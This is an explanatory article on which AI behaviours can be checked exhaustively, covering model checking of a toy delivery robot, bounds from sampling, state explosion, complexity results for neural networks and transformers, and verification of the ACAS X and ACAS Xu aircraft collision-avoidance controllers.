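# Which AI behaviours live in state spaces small enough to check exhaustively

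## What does it mean to check a behaviour exhaustively?

Checking a behaviour exhaustively means establishing that a system meets a requirement in every case that a stated description allows, not just in a sample of cases. Engineers have done this since the 1980s for circuits, communication protocols and control software, mostly by *model checking*. A program takes a finite model of the system and a precise requirement, checks all the model's behaviours, and reports either that the requirement holds or a *counterexample*, which is a concrete run that breaks it. The method finds faults that people miss. Katoen (2019), in the university lecture *Model Checking*, cites the software of NASA's Curiosity rover, where model checking found several subtle flaws in critical parts such as the file system after 145 code reviews.

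AI developers mostly rely on trials instead, running the system on a sample of inputs and counting the failures. For a general-purpose assistant they have little choice, because nobody can list every situation it may meet. But some AI behaviour takes place in a world small enough to check completely. A toy case shows what that involves.

### A robot with 40 states

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with five stops, A to E. The charger is at C, and a door stands between D and E. The battery has four levels, from 3 (full) to 0 (empty). A *state* is everything the model records about the robot and its surroundings at one moment, which here means the robot's stop, its battery level, and whether the door is open or shut. The *state space* is the set of all states the model allows, and here it has 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 members. The model leaves out parcels, the time of day and people.

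A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that picks an action in each state. Suppose this robot has the following one:

- At C, charge unless the battery is full. When it is full, drive to D.
- At D, drive on to E if the door is open and at least two levels remain. Otherwise drive back to C.
- At any other stop, drive towards C, and wait if the door is in the way.

The rule could equally be a neural network, or a language model that receives the state as text. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) covers the language model case. The check needs only the action that the rule outputs.

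The surroundings need rules too. Driving one stop uses one battery level, charging refills the battery, and waiting uses no power. After every step the door is open with probability 1 in 100 and shut otherwise. The states, the available actions and the probabilities of what follows each action make up a *Markov decision process*. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) introduces the idea with a similar robot on a grid of six cells. Moving east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

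A Markov decision process does not specify which action the robot will take. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only the outcomes of those actions are left to chance, and the result is called the *induced Markov chain*. If the policy picks actions at random, the chain's transition probabilities are averages over those choices, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains.

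Finally, the check needs a *property*, a precise statement that the behaviour either satisfies or violates. For example, "the battery never runs out away from the charger" means that no run visits a state where the battery level is 0 and the stop is not C. Model checkers take such statements in a temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The battery example is an "always" property, also called an invariant.

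### Searching the reachable states

The search starts from the initial state, with the robot at C, the battery full and the door shut. It looks up the policy's action there, works out every state that can follow, and adds any new ones to a list. Then it takes the next state from the list and does the same.

| State | Action | New states |
|---|---|---|
| C, 3, shut | drive to D | D, 2, shut; D, 2, open |
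| D, 2, shut | drive back to C | C, 1, shut; C, 1, open |
| D, 2, open | drive on to E | E, 1, shut; E, 1, open |
| C, 1, shut | charge | C, 3, open |
| C, 1, open | charge | none |
| E, 1, shut | wait | none |
| E, 1, open | drive back to D | D, 0, shut; D, 0, open |

The failure is in the last line, where the robot is at D with an empty battery. Reading the table backwards gives the counterexample, in which the robot reaches D, finds the door open, goes through, and runs out of battery on the way home, one stop short of the charger. If the search continues, the three states still on the list lead to no new ones, and it stops after finding 10 *reachable states*, which are the states that at least one run can visit. No run under this policy visits the other 30.

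Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Verification*, explains why such a search can be trusted. It must stop, because there are finitely many states and it explores each one at most once. By induction, it visits every reachable state, since each is either an initial state or the successor of another reachable state. The same reasoning in reverse shows that it never visits an unreachable one.

Tripakis also points out a trap in the standard definitions, under which only endless runs count towards an "always" property. If the model let the stranded robot's run end at D with the battery flat, that run would not count, and the policy would formally pass. So the checker should look for dead ends first, or the model should let a stranded robot stand still for ever so that its run counts.

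A simple fix is to have the robot always turn back at D. A new search then finds six reachable states (C with level 3, D with level 2, and C with level 1, each with the door open or shut). None has an empty battery away from the charger, so the property holds for this model however long the robot runs.

### When moves can fail

If the wheels slip on one move in twenty, leaving the robot in place but still costing it a level, even the repaired policy can strand the robot. To find out how likely that is, we run the same search but record a probability with each successor. The search reaches 14 states. The door doesn't affect this policy, so we can leave it out of the calculation.

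Write x(D, 2) for the probability that a robot at D with two levels left strands before it gets back to the charger, and likewise for the other states. Then:

- x(D, 0) = 1, because the robot is already stranded.
- x(D, 1) = 0.05 × x(D, 0) = 0.05, because only a slip does harm.
- x(D, 2) = 0.05 × x(D, 1) = 0.0025.
- x(C, 3) = 0.95 × x(D, 2) + 0.05 × x(C, 3), because a slip at the charger costs only a recharge and a second try.

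The last equation gives x(C, 3) = 0.0025, or one trip in 400, without simulating any trips. A probabilistic model checker does the same on a larger scale, solving for the whole chain up to a small numerical error. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, these tools mostly use value iteration, which passes over the states repeatedly, getting closer to the answer each time.

If the robot gets stranded on one trip in 400, it has about a 22% chance of getting stranded at least once in 100 trips, and over an unlimited number of trips it gets stranded with probability 1. A probabilistic property therefore often needs a time horizon, such as a trip, a day or a number of steps.

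### Enumeration, proof and sampling

The searches above use *enumeration*, which checks every case one at a time. A *proof* can cover many cases at once. For example, under the repaired policy on a floor without slips, whenever the robot is at D, its battery is exactly one level below full. This holds at the start because the robot is not at D. It remains true after every step because the robot leaves C only when its battery is full and turns back as soon as it reaches D. So the robot never runs flat at D, provided that a full charge is at least two levels. With a 1,000-level battery, there would be 10,000 states to enumerate, but the proof would stay the same length.

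Software can exploit this kind of regularity without a human having to find the argument. *Symbolic* methods do this by storing sets of states as formulas or compressed diagrams instead of lists. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reports that symbolic methods made it possible to analyse models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states each. Enumeration and proof both count as exhaustive because both cover every case.

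*Sampling* runs the system a limited number of times and infers how it behaves in the remaining cases. Suppose n independent trips pass without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, we can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

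Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. The rule also accounts for a well-known figure for self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is three divided by 275 million.

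AI evaluation uses the same arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 299 clean tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, calls for a few hundred runs per test condition for the same reason. The number of tests needed rises quickly as harms get rarer. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 harmless responses multiply the odds that the harm rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence.

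The 3/n bound also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Someone who tests the original robot policy only in the evening, when the door is always shut, can watch a million perfect trips and learn nothing about how it behaves in the daytime. Even if the door behaves as it does in the model, 50 trips would show no fault about 60% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two problems for language models. Users may send different queries from the testers, and they send far more. Evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

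The exhaustive search listed both the open door and the shut one, although the shut one is 99 times as likely. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) makes the general point that simulation works poorly when the states of interest are rare, whereas rarity does not hinder an exhaustive search. An exhaustive search becomes harder as the number of states grows, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of things the model records.

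### One decision or a whole run

The original policy strands the robot, although its low-battery rule might have made it look safe before the search. Under that rule, the robot never drives away from the charger with one battery level left. This is a property of single decisions, so checking it means looking at the action in each of the ten states with battery level 1. All ten pass, but the decision that leads to the stranding comes one step earlier, at level 2, where the rule does not apply.

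An *open-loop* check tests single decisions, while a *closed-loop* check tests whole runs, in which each decision changes what the system faces next. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) found that the two results can differ greatly in either direction for small neural networks driving a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, keep at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. A single wrong action can cause this if it occurs in a state that every run passes through. When the taxi only had to complete two jobs, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still succeeded with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

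Sampling has the same gap. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, and that has failed ten trials out of ten at each of them. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record guarantees, at 97.5% confidence, a completion risk of at most 1% over at least 169 attempts in deployment. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same guarantee covers only 10 attempts. The test results are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how one attempt affects the next.

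### What the result rests on

An exhaustive result needs a set of cases that is finite or that a formula can cover as a whole. It also needs a property that can be stated formally. "The battery never runs out away from the charger" can be written as a condition on states, but "the robot does not get in people's way" cannot be if the model contains no people. Finally, the proof relies on a formal description of the environment, called a *world model*, which must match the world in the respects that matter.

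A checker can enforce the first two conditions, because it will not run without them. The third is an assumption that computing inside the model cannot test. Katoen lists this among the drawbacks of model checking, since the results are only as good as the model. The repaired policy passed its six-state check in a model in which the wheels never slip. On a floor where they slip one time in twenty, the proof remains valid for that model, but the robot strands on one trip in 400.

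To find out which kind of floor the building has, someone has to drive the robot and count how often it slips. The 3/n bound therefore applies again, this time to the model's assumption about the floor. Ruling out a slip rate above one in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 moves without a slip, on floors like the ones where the robot will work.

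## How small must a state space be?

The delivery robot has 40 states, and each variable added to its model multiplies that number, a growth engineers call *state explosion*. A parcel, which may be bound for any of the five stops or absent, brings the total to 240. A person, who may be at any stop or elsewhere, brings it to 1,440, and the hour of the day brings it to 34,560. A second robot, with its own stop, battery level and parcel, multiplies the total by 120, to about 4.1 million.

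### Sizes and times

Whether a computer can check every state depends on the number of states and how long each check takes. Controllers for aircraft collision avoidance take only a few numbers as input. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) rounded those numbers to a grid of 32 distances, 41 × 41 angles and 4 × 4 speeds, and ran two small neural networks on every combination, using one processor core. Ordinary software can have more cases. For example, a function of one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs. A programmer's comment in *float test.cc*, a test file from the open-source command-line shell Oil Shell, gives the time needed to try them all without parallel processing.

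| Cases | What they are | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | inputs to which one collision-avoidance rule applies | 0.002 seconds |
| 860,672 | all inputs on the collision-avoidance grid | 0.4 to 0.9 seconds |
| 4.3 billion | all values of one 32-bit number | 12 minutes |
| 500 billion | any system checked at the same rate | about a day (calculated) |
| 1.8 × 10^19 | all pairs of 32-bit numbers | about 98,000 years (calculated) |

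The calculated rows assume the speed of the 12-minute test, about 6 million checks a second. At that speed, adding a second 32-bit argument to the function would increase the testing time from 12 minutes to 98,000 years. A single 64-bit argument would take as long to test, because it has as many possible values as a pair of 32-bit ones. Watanabe (2015), in a message to a programmers' mailing list, quotes an estimate of 50 years for testing all 64-bit values, but that would require almost 12 billion checks a second.

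### Counting prompts

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and a computer can check 1,000 prompts a second. Checking every one-token prompt would take just over three minutes. Checking all 4 × 10^10 two-token prompts would take about 1.3 years, and checking all 8 × 10^15 three-token prompts would take about 250,000 years. With a thousand times as much hardware, the three-token prompts would take about 250 years and the four-token prompts would take about 50 million years.

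A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is finite. But if it holds 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts that fill it has about 530,000 digits.

The problem is worse for agents, because their state includes what they have already read and written. If a tool returns one of ten results and the agent calls it 20 times, there are 10^20 possible histories. One kilobyte of saved notes has more than 10^2,400 possible values.

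The number of prompts to check stays small only if something restricts which prompts the model can receive. If a program writes the prompt from the state of a small modelled world, there is one prompt per state, so the delivery robot would need 40 prompts however large the model's vocabulary is. This works only if the model carries no memory from one step to the next, which is why the title of the paper by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb includes the word "memoryless". At 1,000 checks a second, checking a world with 86 million states takes about a day.

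### Covering states without listing them all

The simplest way to check fewer states is to visit only those the policy can reach. With a 1,000-level battery, the robot's model has 10,000 states, but the repaired policy still reaches only six. The reachable states depend on the policy, so changing the policy requires a new search.

Symmetry can shrink the state space when a system has interchangeable parts. Ten identical robots, each with 20 combinations of stop and battery level, have 20^10 joint states, or about 10 trillion. If they all follow the same policy and the property being checked doesn't single out a robot, the checker needs only the number of robots in each combination. That leaves about 20 million cases.

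Independent steps can also produce needless states because they can happen in any order. If two robots in separate corridors each take ten steps, there are 121 combinations of progress. A checker can let one robot finish before the other starts, and so visit only 21 of them. This is enough when the property does not depend on how far both robots have got.

Symbolic methods avoid listing states. *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) used *binary decision diagrams*, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions whose branches merge wherever the remaining questions are the same. For example, four switches a, b, c and d have 7 positions in which a and b are both on or c and d are both on. A list of these positions has 7 entries, while the diagram has 4 questions. With 50 such pairs of switches, the list has about 10^30 entries and the diagram has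 100 questions. But the diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and it needs more than 10^15 if the first switch of every pair comes before the second switch of any.

The search starts with the diagram for the initial states, computes the diagram for all states reachable in one more step, and combines the two. It repeats this until the diagram stops changing, which is easy to detect because each set of states has exactly one diagram for a given order of questions.

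*Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992, journal version) reports that methods that listed states individually could then handle at most 10^8 reachable states. The symbolic method, which represents sets of states as diagrams, checked a simple processor circuit that reads two numbers from registers, combines them and writes back the result. With 12-bit registers, the circuit had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. An 8-bit version took about 22 minutes to check on a workstation of the time. The diagrams grew only in proportion to register width, because each bit position passes just a few signals to the next.

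Burch and colleagues warn that the diagrams would quickly have become unmanageable if the circuit had multiplied numbers, because multiplication passes far more information between bit positions. Neural networks are likely to cause the same problem, because each unit usually depends on every unit in the previous layer.

*Abstraction* merges states that differ only in details that seem not to matter. Suppose the robot with the 1,000-level battery starts at A, fully charged, and has to get to the charger at C. To reduce the number of states, the model might record the battery only as "charged" or "empty". The abstract state "at A, charged" then covers 999 battery levels, including level 1, from which the robot would reach B with an empty battery. The checker therefore reports a stranding that cannot happen if the robot starts full. Splitting "charged" into "full" and "partly charged" removes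 this false alarm, because a robot that leaves A full reaches B partly charged, and its next stop is the charger. The property now holds in the 30-state model, so it also holds in the 10,000-state model.

Checking an abstract model instead of the detailed one gives up completeness. A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can settle every case given enough time. Proofs from the abstract model are sound as long as it includes every run of the detailed one. But if the verifier finds a violation in the abstract model, someone has to check whether the detailed model really has such a run. Exact probabilities are usually lost as well, because the merged states may have different ones.

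### What theory rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) states that if some programs have a given property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. It assumes a judge function that marks each output as acceptable or unacceptable for its input, and concludes that no verifier can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether the judge function would mark every output acceptable.

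The proof shows that such a verifier would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general. For any program, one can build a model that first runs the program and behaves acceptably only if the program finishes. By checking whether the model behaves acceptably, the verifier would determine whether the program stops.

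The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not apply to a system with a fixed number of states. Suppose a system has N states and no outside input or randomness. Within N steps it either halts or returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle for ever. Running it for N steps therefore shows whether it halts.

Complexity theory is the study of how long such questions take to settle. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. It is *NP-complete* if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

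*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies the problem of deciding whether any input in a region bounded by linear inequalities produces an output in another such region. The networks are made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The paper repairs an earlier, flawed proof that this problem is NP-complete, and shows that it remains NP-complete with a single hidden layer and a single output. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and standard methods solve the problem quickly, but n units have up to 2^n on-off patterns. The smaller of Jia and Rinard's two networks has 250 hidden units, and so up to about 10^75 patterns, but only 860,672 inputs on its grid, so enumerating the inputs is far better for that network.

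Deployed networks often use numbers rounded to a few bits, and a proof about the unrounded network may not hold for the rounded one. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that exact verification of rounded networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Most researchers believe that this class of problems, PSPACE, is larger than NP.

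*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) argues that this result is widely misunderstood. It traces the extra difficulty to the specification language, which can refer to individual bits, and not to the rounding. The hardness proof also writes the number of bits as a numeral, so a few digits can specify numbers millions of bits long. The paper shows that for a network with fixed precision, the problem is NP-complete in either specification language. A bad input is then a short certificate of the violation, which can be checked by running the network on it.

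Networks that accept inputs of any size, such as graph neural networks, which take in collections of linked items, are harder to check. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves the result in its title. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the result holds even without the shorthand for the number of bits.

Language models use the transformer architecture. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can decide if a transformer that classifies text accepts any text at all. No algorithm can do this for a class of transformers that theorists commonly study, which has no limit on precision or length. With fixed-precision arithmetic the problem is decidable but *NEXPTIME-hard*, so even a certificate showing that the transformer accepts some text may be exponentially long.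 *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the problem is *EXPSPACE-complete* for a simplified fixed-precision transformer, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. A fairly small transformer can implement a counter so large that the length of the shortest text it accepts is doubly exponential in the transformer's size.

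No context window would hold such a text. Sälzer and colleagues also show that when the text's length is limited, and a limit of n adds n to the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete for the transformers they study. So for a language model with a fixed context window, the question is decidable, and the obstacle is the number of prompts.

These are worst-case results, so they don't settle whether a particular network is hard to check. But no shortcut can work every time, even on finite systems. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a checker that is never wrong but may answer "don't know". For any size T, the paper constructs a graph with T nodes on which the checker needs almost T steps to establish that one node is unreachable from another. A person who assumes that the checker is never wrong can prove this unreachability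 in a few lines. The graph represents the run of a program that calls the checker on itself and halts only if the checker answers that the program will not halt in time. The construction needs a system that contains its own checker, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts for simpler systems like the delivery robot.

### Would it help to build only systems that halt?

Melo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that no verifier can handle arbitrary models, so developers should build only from parts with proven properties and guarantee that the resulting system halts. An ordinary feed-forward network always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker could run all 2^L inputs and submit each output to the judge function, which makes the problem "decidable, though intractable". An agent may never halt, because an outer loop can keep calling the model. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a step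 counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state.

Halting matters less for decidability here than the paper's title suggests. A program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and output "bad" if the other program has finished by then and "fine" if it hasn't. It would halt on every input, but to prove that it never outputs "bad", a verifier would have to prove that the other program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general. The feed-forward case is decidable because the network both halts and has inputs of a fixed length. The delivery robot never halts, but a search of six states was enough to check it.

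In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a system that rewrites itself needs a safety guarantee that covers every finite structure, however large, because it could turn into any of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. Exhaustive search can still decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, although the problem can be PSPACE-hard.

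That follows only if the system can also acquire unlimited memory. On a machine with fixed memory, the program code is part of the state, and every version of itself that the system could write belongs to one finite state space. Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply to that space, though it would be far too large to search.

The halting proposal has the same problem with size. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable scale, but there are more five-token prompts than that. A step counter limits the length of a run, but 20 tool calls with ten possible results each still allow 10^20 different runs.

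Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to skip verification and run the judge on every output, replacing any it rejects with a harmless default. This needs no enumeration and works for any model that halts, provided that the judge is correct. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The judge would also have to account for later consequences, because one that applied only the robot's low-battery rule would have approved every decision that led to the robot being stranded at D.

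## Which learned controllers have been checked on every input?

Researchers have run complete checks on two kinds of controller for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One is a very large table of advice for pilots, which a computer derived by optimisation. The other is a small neural network trained to imitate such a table.

### A table with 648 billion states

Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns of an impending collision and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold. TCAS follows hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that even small changes to those rules can shift the collision risk and the false alarm rate in ways that are hard to predict.

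The designers of its successor, ACAS X, instead used a Markov decision process. This model describes how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and it assigns a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to disturbing the pilot. *Dynamic programming*, which works backwards from outcomes to the best action in each state, turns the model into a table of scores. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advice with the highest score.

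In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked run 13, a development version of the system. Each of its states combines seven quantities.

| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | 45 |
| Own vertical speed | 25 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 25 |
| Previous advice, and whether the pilot seems to be following it | 33 |
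| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Direction of the relative motion | 37 |
| All combinations | 648,591,384,375 |

The advice at each of these points is easy to look up but harder to judge, because a pilot can follow the same advice in infinitely many ways. For example, "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" sets no upper limit on the climb.

### From a proof to an arithmetic check

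The harm to avoid is a near mid-air collision, which aviation defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each piece of advice, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which no permitted way of following the advice leads to a near-collision.

For the climb advice, the slowest permitted response is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), then hold that rate. Any other permitted response keeps the aircraft on or above this path. So the advice is safe if the other aircraft is more than 100 feet below that path whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally.

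Suppose both aircraft are flying level, 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 200 feet per second, and the pilot reacts at once. They come within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds. By then, the slowest permitted climb, at 25 feet per second, has gained about 399 feet (25 × 17.5, minus 39 feet lost while building up to that speed). The climb advice is therefore safe if the other aircraft starts less than about 299 feet above, which leaves a vertical gap of at least 100 feet. Because the calculation uses the slowest permitted climb, it covers every way the pilot might follow the advice.

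The general formula has more cases but works the same way. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no near-collision can occur as long as every advisory comes from its safe region. The proof uses symbols for speeds, delays and accelerations, so it still holds when the designers change the table, and only the arithmetic has to be rerun.

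### What the comparison found

With a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no better advice available. The other 15,160,434,734 points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice fell outside its safe region although some other advice was provably safe. With a pilot who reacts at once, 2.4% of the points were counterexamples.

The 97.7% includes encounters that no advice could be shown to resolve, such as two aircraft at the same height and too close to manoeuvre, so it is not a safety rate. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts these encounters separately for the roughly 196 billion points at which the previous advice was "clear of conflict". With a 3-second delay and the same limit on the pilot's acceleration, about 15 billion of these points were counterexamples and 11.6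 billion had no provably safe advice.

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an aircraft 1,200 feet higher that is descending just as fast. If both carried on, they would pass with about 1,000 feet between them. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off and the other aircraft descends into a near-collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the ACAS X team began improving that part of the system. According to the 2016 paper, the team's own simulations also found a fault of this kind, so sampling had not missed it altogether.

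Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms. The 2015 analysis assumed that the pilot follows the first advice indefinitely, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice every second. The 2016 paper therefore proved a second set of regions, which require only that some later advice can still prevent the near-collision. The comparison ran for about eight days on 480 processor cores and left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

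These are more serious, because no later order can keep the aircraft apart. In one, the pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the other aircraft, 300 feet above, is descending at 3,000. An immediate order to climb would have worked, but the order in the table is to maintain the descent. By the time the order can change, it is too late to climb, and the strongest descent available, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to get out of the way.

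### What it assumed and left out

The proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot complies within the stated delay and acceleration. It also assumes that the system has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft. In flight, ACAS X uses several weighted estimates of the state, as Katz and colleagues describe, so its advice may differ from the table's entry for the true state.

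The comparison also covered only the grid points. Between grid points, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points, and the advice with the highest blended score may not have the highest score at any of those points. Suppose that "climb" scores 10, "level off" 9 and "descend" 0 at one point, and that "climb" scores 0, "level off" 9 and "descend" 10 at the next. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" both score 5, so "level off" has the highest score, at 9. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

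The check left out three other things. ACAS X adjusts its scores during flight to account for the ground and to coordinate with other equipped aircraft, and including those adjustments would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger. The model had only one intruder, which had no avoidance system of its own. It also did not include a recently added advisory for encounters with several aircraft.

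The system has since entered service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, dates from 2018, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it in 2022, and it was approved in European airspace in March 2025. EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) revised the standard. The billions of counterexamples come from run 13 and may not apply to the table now in use, but anyone with access to the current table could compare it with the same safe regions.

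Other versions are further behind. The standard for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, dates from 2020, and the US Federal Aviation Administration signed the related order in February 2026 (FAA, 2026). The standard for helicopters still had no document number in a later FAA list from June (FAA, 2026).

US rules still require only TCAS. After a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, US accident investigators recommended making ACAS X compulsory, according to The Air Current. In April 2026, the House passed a bill that would require aircraft that carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). On 7 December, negotiators announced a compromise with the Senate whose main equipment requirement is instead a receiver that shows pilots nearby aircraft. ABC News expected a vote that week (*Congress ready to vote on aviation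 safety reforms*, 2026).

### The same kind of advice in a neural network

ACAS Xu also advises turns, and its table for turns has 120 million points with five scores each. Even after the designers shrank it by a factor of 180, the table takes over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a neural network trained to reproduce the scores. The network needed 2.4 megabytes but was 50 times slower than looking up scores in the table.

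To recover the speed, they split the table by two of its inputs, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice. They then trained a network of about 11,000 parameters on each of the 45 smaller tables. Only one network runs for any given state, so the set was slightly faster than the original table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the original table.

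Checking the table would not verify the networks, because they do not reproduce it exactly. The original single network gave different advice from the table at 2% of the table's points. A network also accepts every value between those points. Julian and colleagues suggested checking the networks with verifiers that analyse their internal computation.

Jia and Rinard changed the controller instead. They put a rounding step q in front of the network f, so that the deployed controller is

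f^q(x) = f(q(x)).

Here x is the sensor reading, and q moves each of its five numbers to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The remaining two inputs select the network, as in the 45-network design. Each network therefore receives only the grid's 860,672 points, however many readings the sensors can produce. The larger of the two test networks, which has seven hidden layers of 100 units, ran on all of these points in 0.866 seconds. The open-source training table has 35 combinations of the other two inputs, so checking a full set of 35 networks of this size would take about 30 seconds.

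A requirement in this setting has the form "for every x, if P(x) holds, then R(f^q(x)) holds". P describes a kind of situation, and R is the condition the output must satisfy. The checker collects the rounded version of every x for which P holds and runs the network on each. Every real input that satisfies P rounds to one of these points, so the check also covers the inputs between them, which the ACAS X comparison could not do.

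Jia and Rinard ran their timing test on property 9, which requires the advice "strong left" when a nearby intruder is in a certain position, even if the previous advice was "weak right". They counted 60 grid points inside the region the property covers and checked them in 0.002 seconds on one processor core. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's interior, took 0.622 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one on several cores. They reported these times but not whether the networks passed.

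The definition requires checking more than those 60 points, because inputs near the edge of the region can round to a point outside it. The 60 points include only two values of the angle to the intruder, −0.31 and −0.16 radians, but the region's lowest angle, −0.4, rounds to −0.47, which adds another 30 points. Running the whole grid covers these points and still takes under a second.

ReluVal also solves a harder problem, because it checks the network without rounding its inputs. Rounding makes the check faster but the controller somewhat less accurate. Neighbouring angles on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. Jia and Rinard defend this by citing Julian and colleagues' simulations, in which the table itself used the nearest grid point and gave effective advice. But Julian and colleagues attributed some of the networks' successes over the table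 to smoother behaviour between grid points, which rounding removes. Even on the grid, the larger network matched the table's preferred advice at 98.54% of points and differed at about 12,600.

Enumeration can also test the actual flight code. Running the deployed program on the target hardware, or on an accurate simulation of it, captures the processor's rounding errors, which many verifiers do not model accurately.

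### Why these controllers and few others

Both checks were possible only because the networks had few inputs. If the larger network had five more inputs, each taking 41 values, as the angles do, running it on the whole grid would take about three years instead of under a second. A controller that steers from camera images has thousands of inputs.

Having few actions also helped. Jeannin and colleagues could construct safe regions by hand because ACAS X has fewer than 20 kinds of advice, almost all of which set an upper or lower limit on vertical speed. Because aviation defines a near-collision in feet, they could also prove a link between a single piece of advice and what happens afterwards. Property 9 has no such proof, so a network that always outputs "strong left" where the property requires it might still steer the aircraft into a collision later in the flight.

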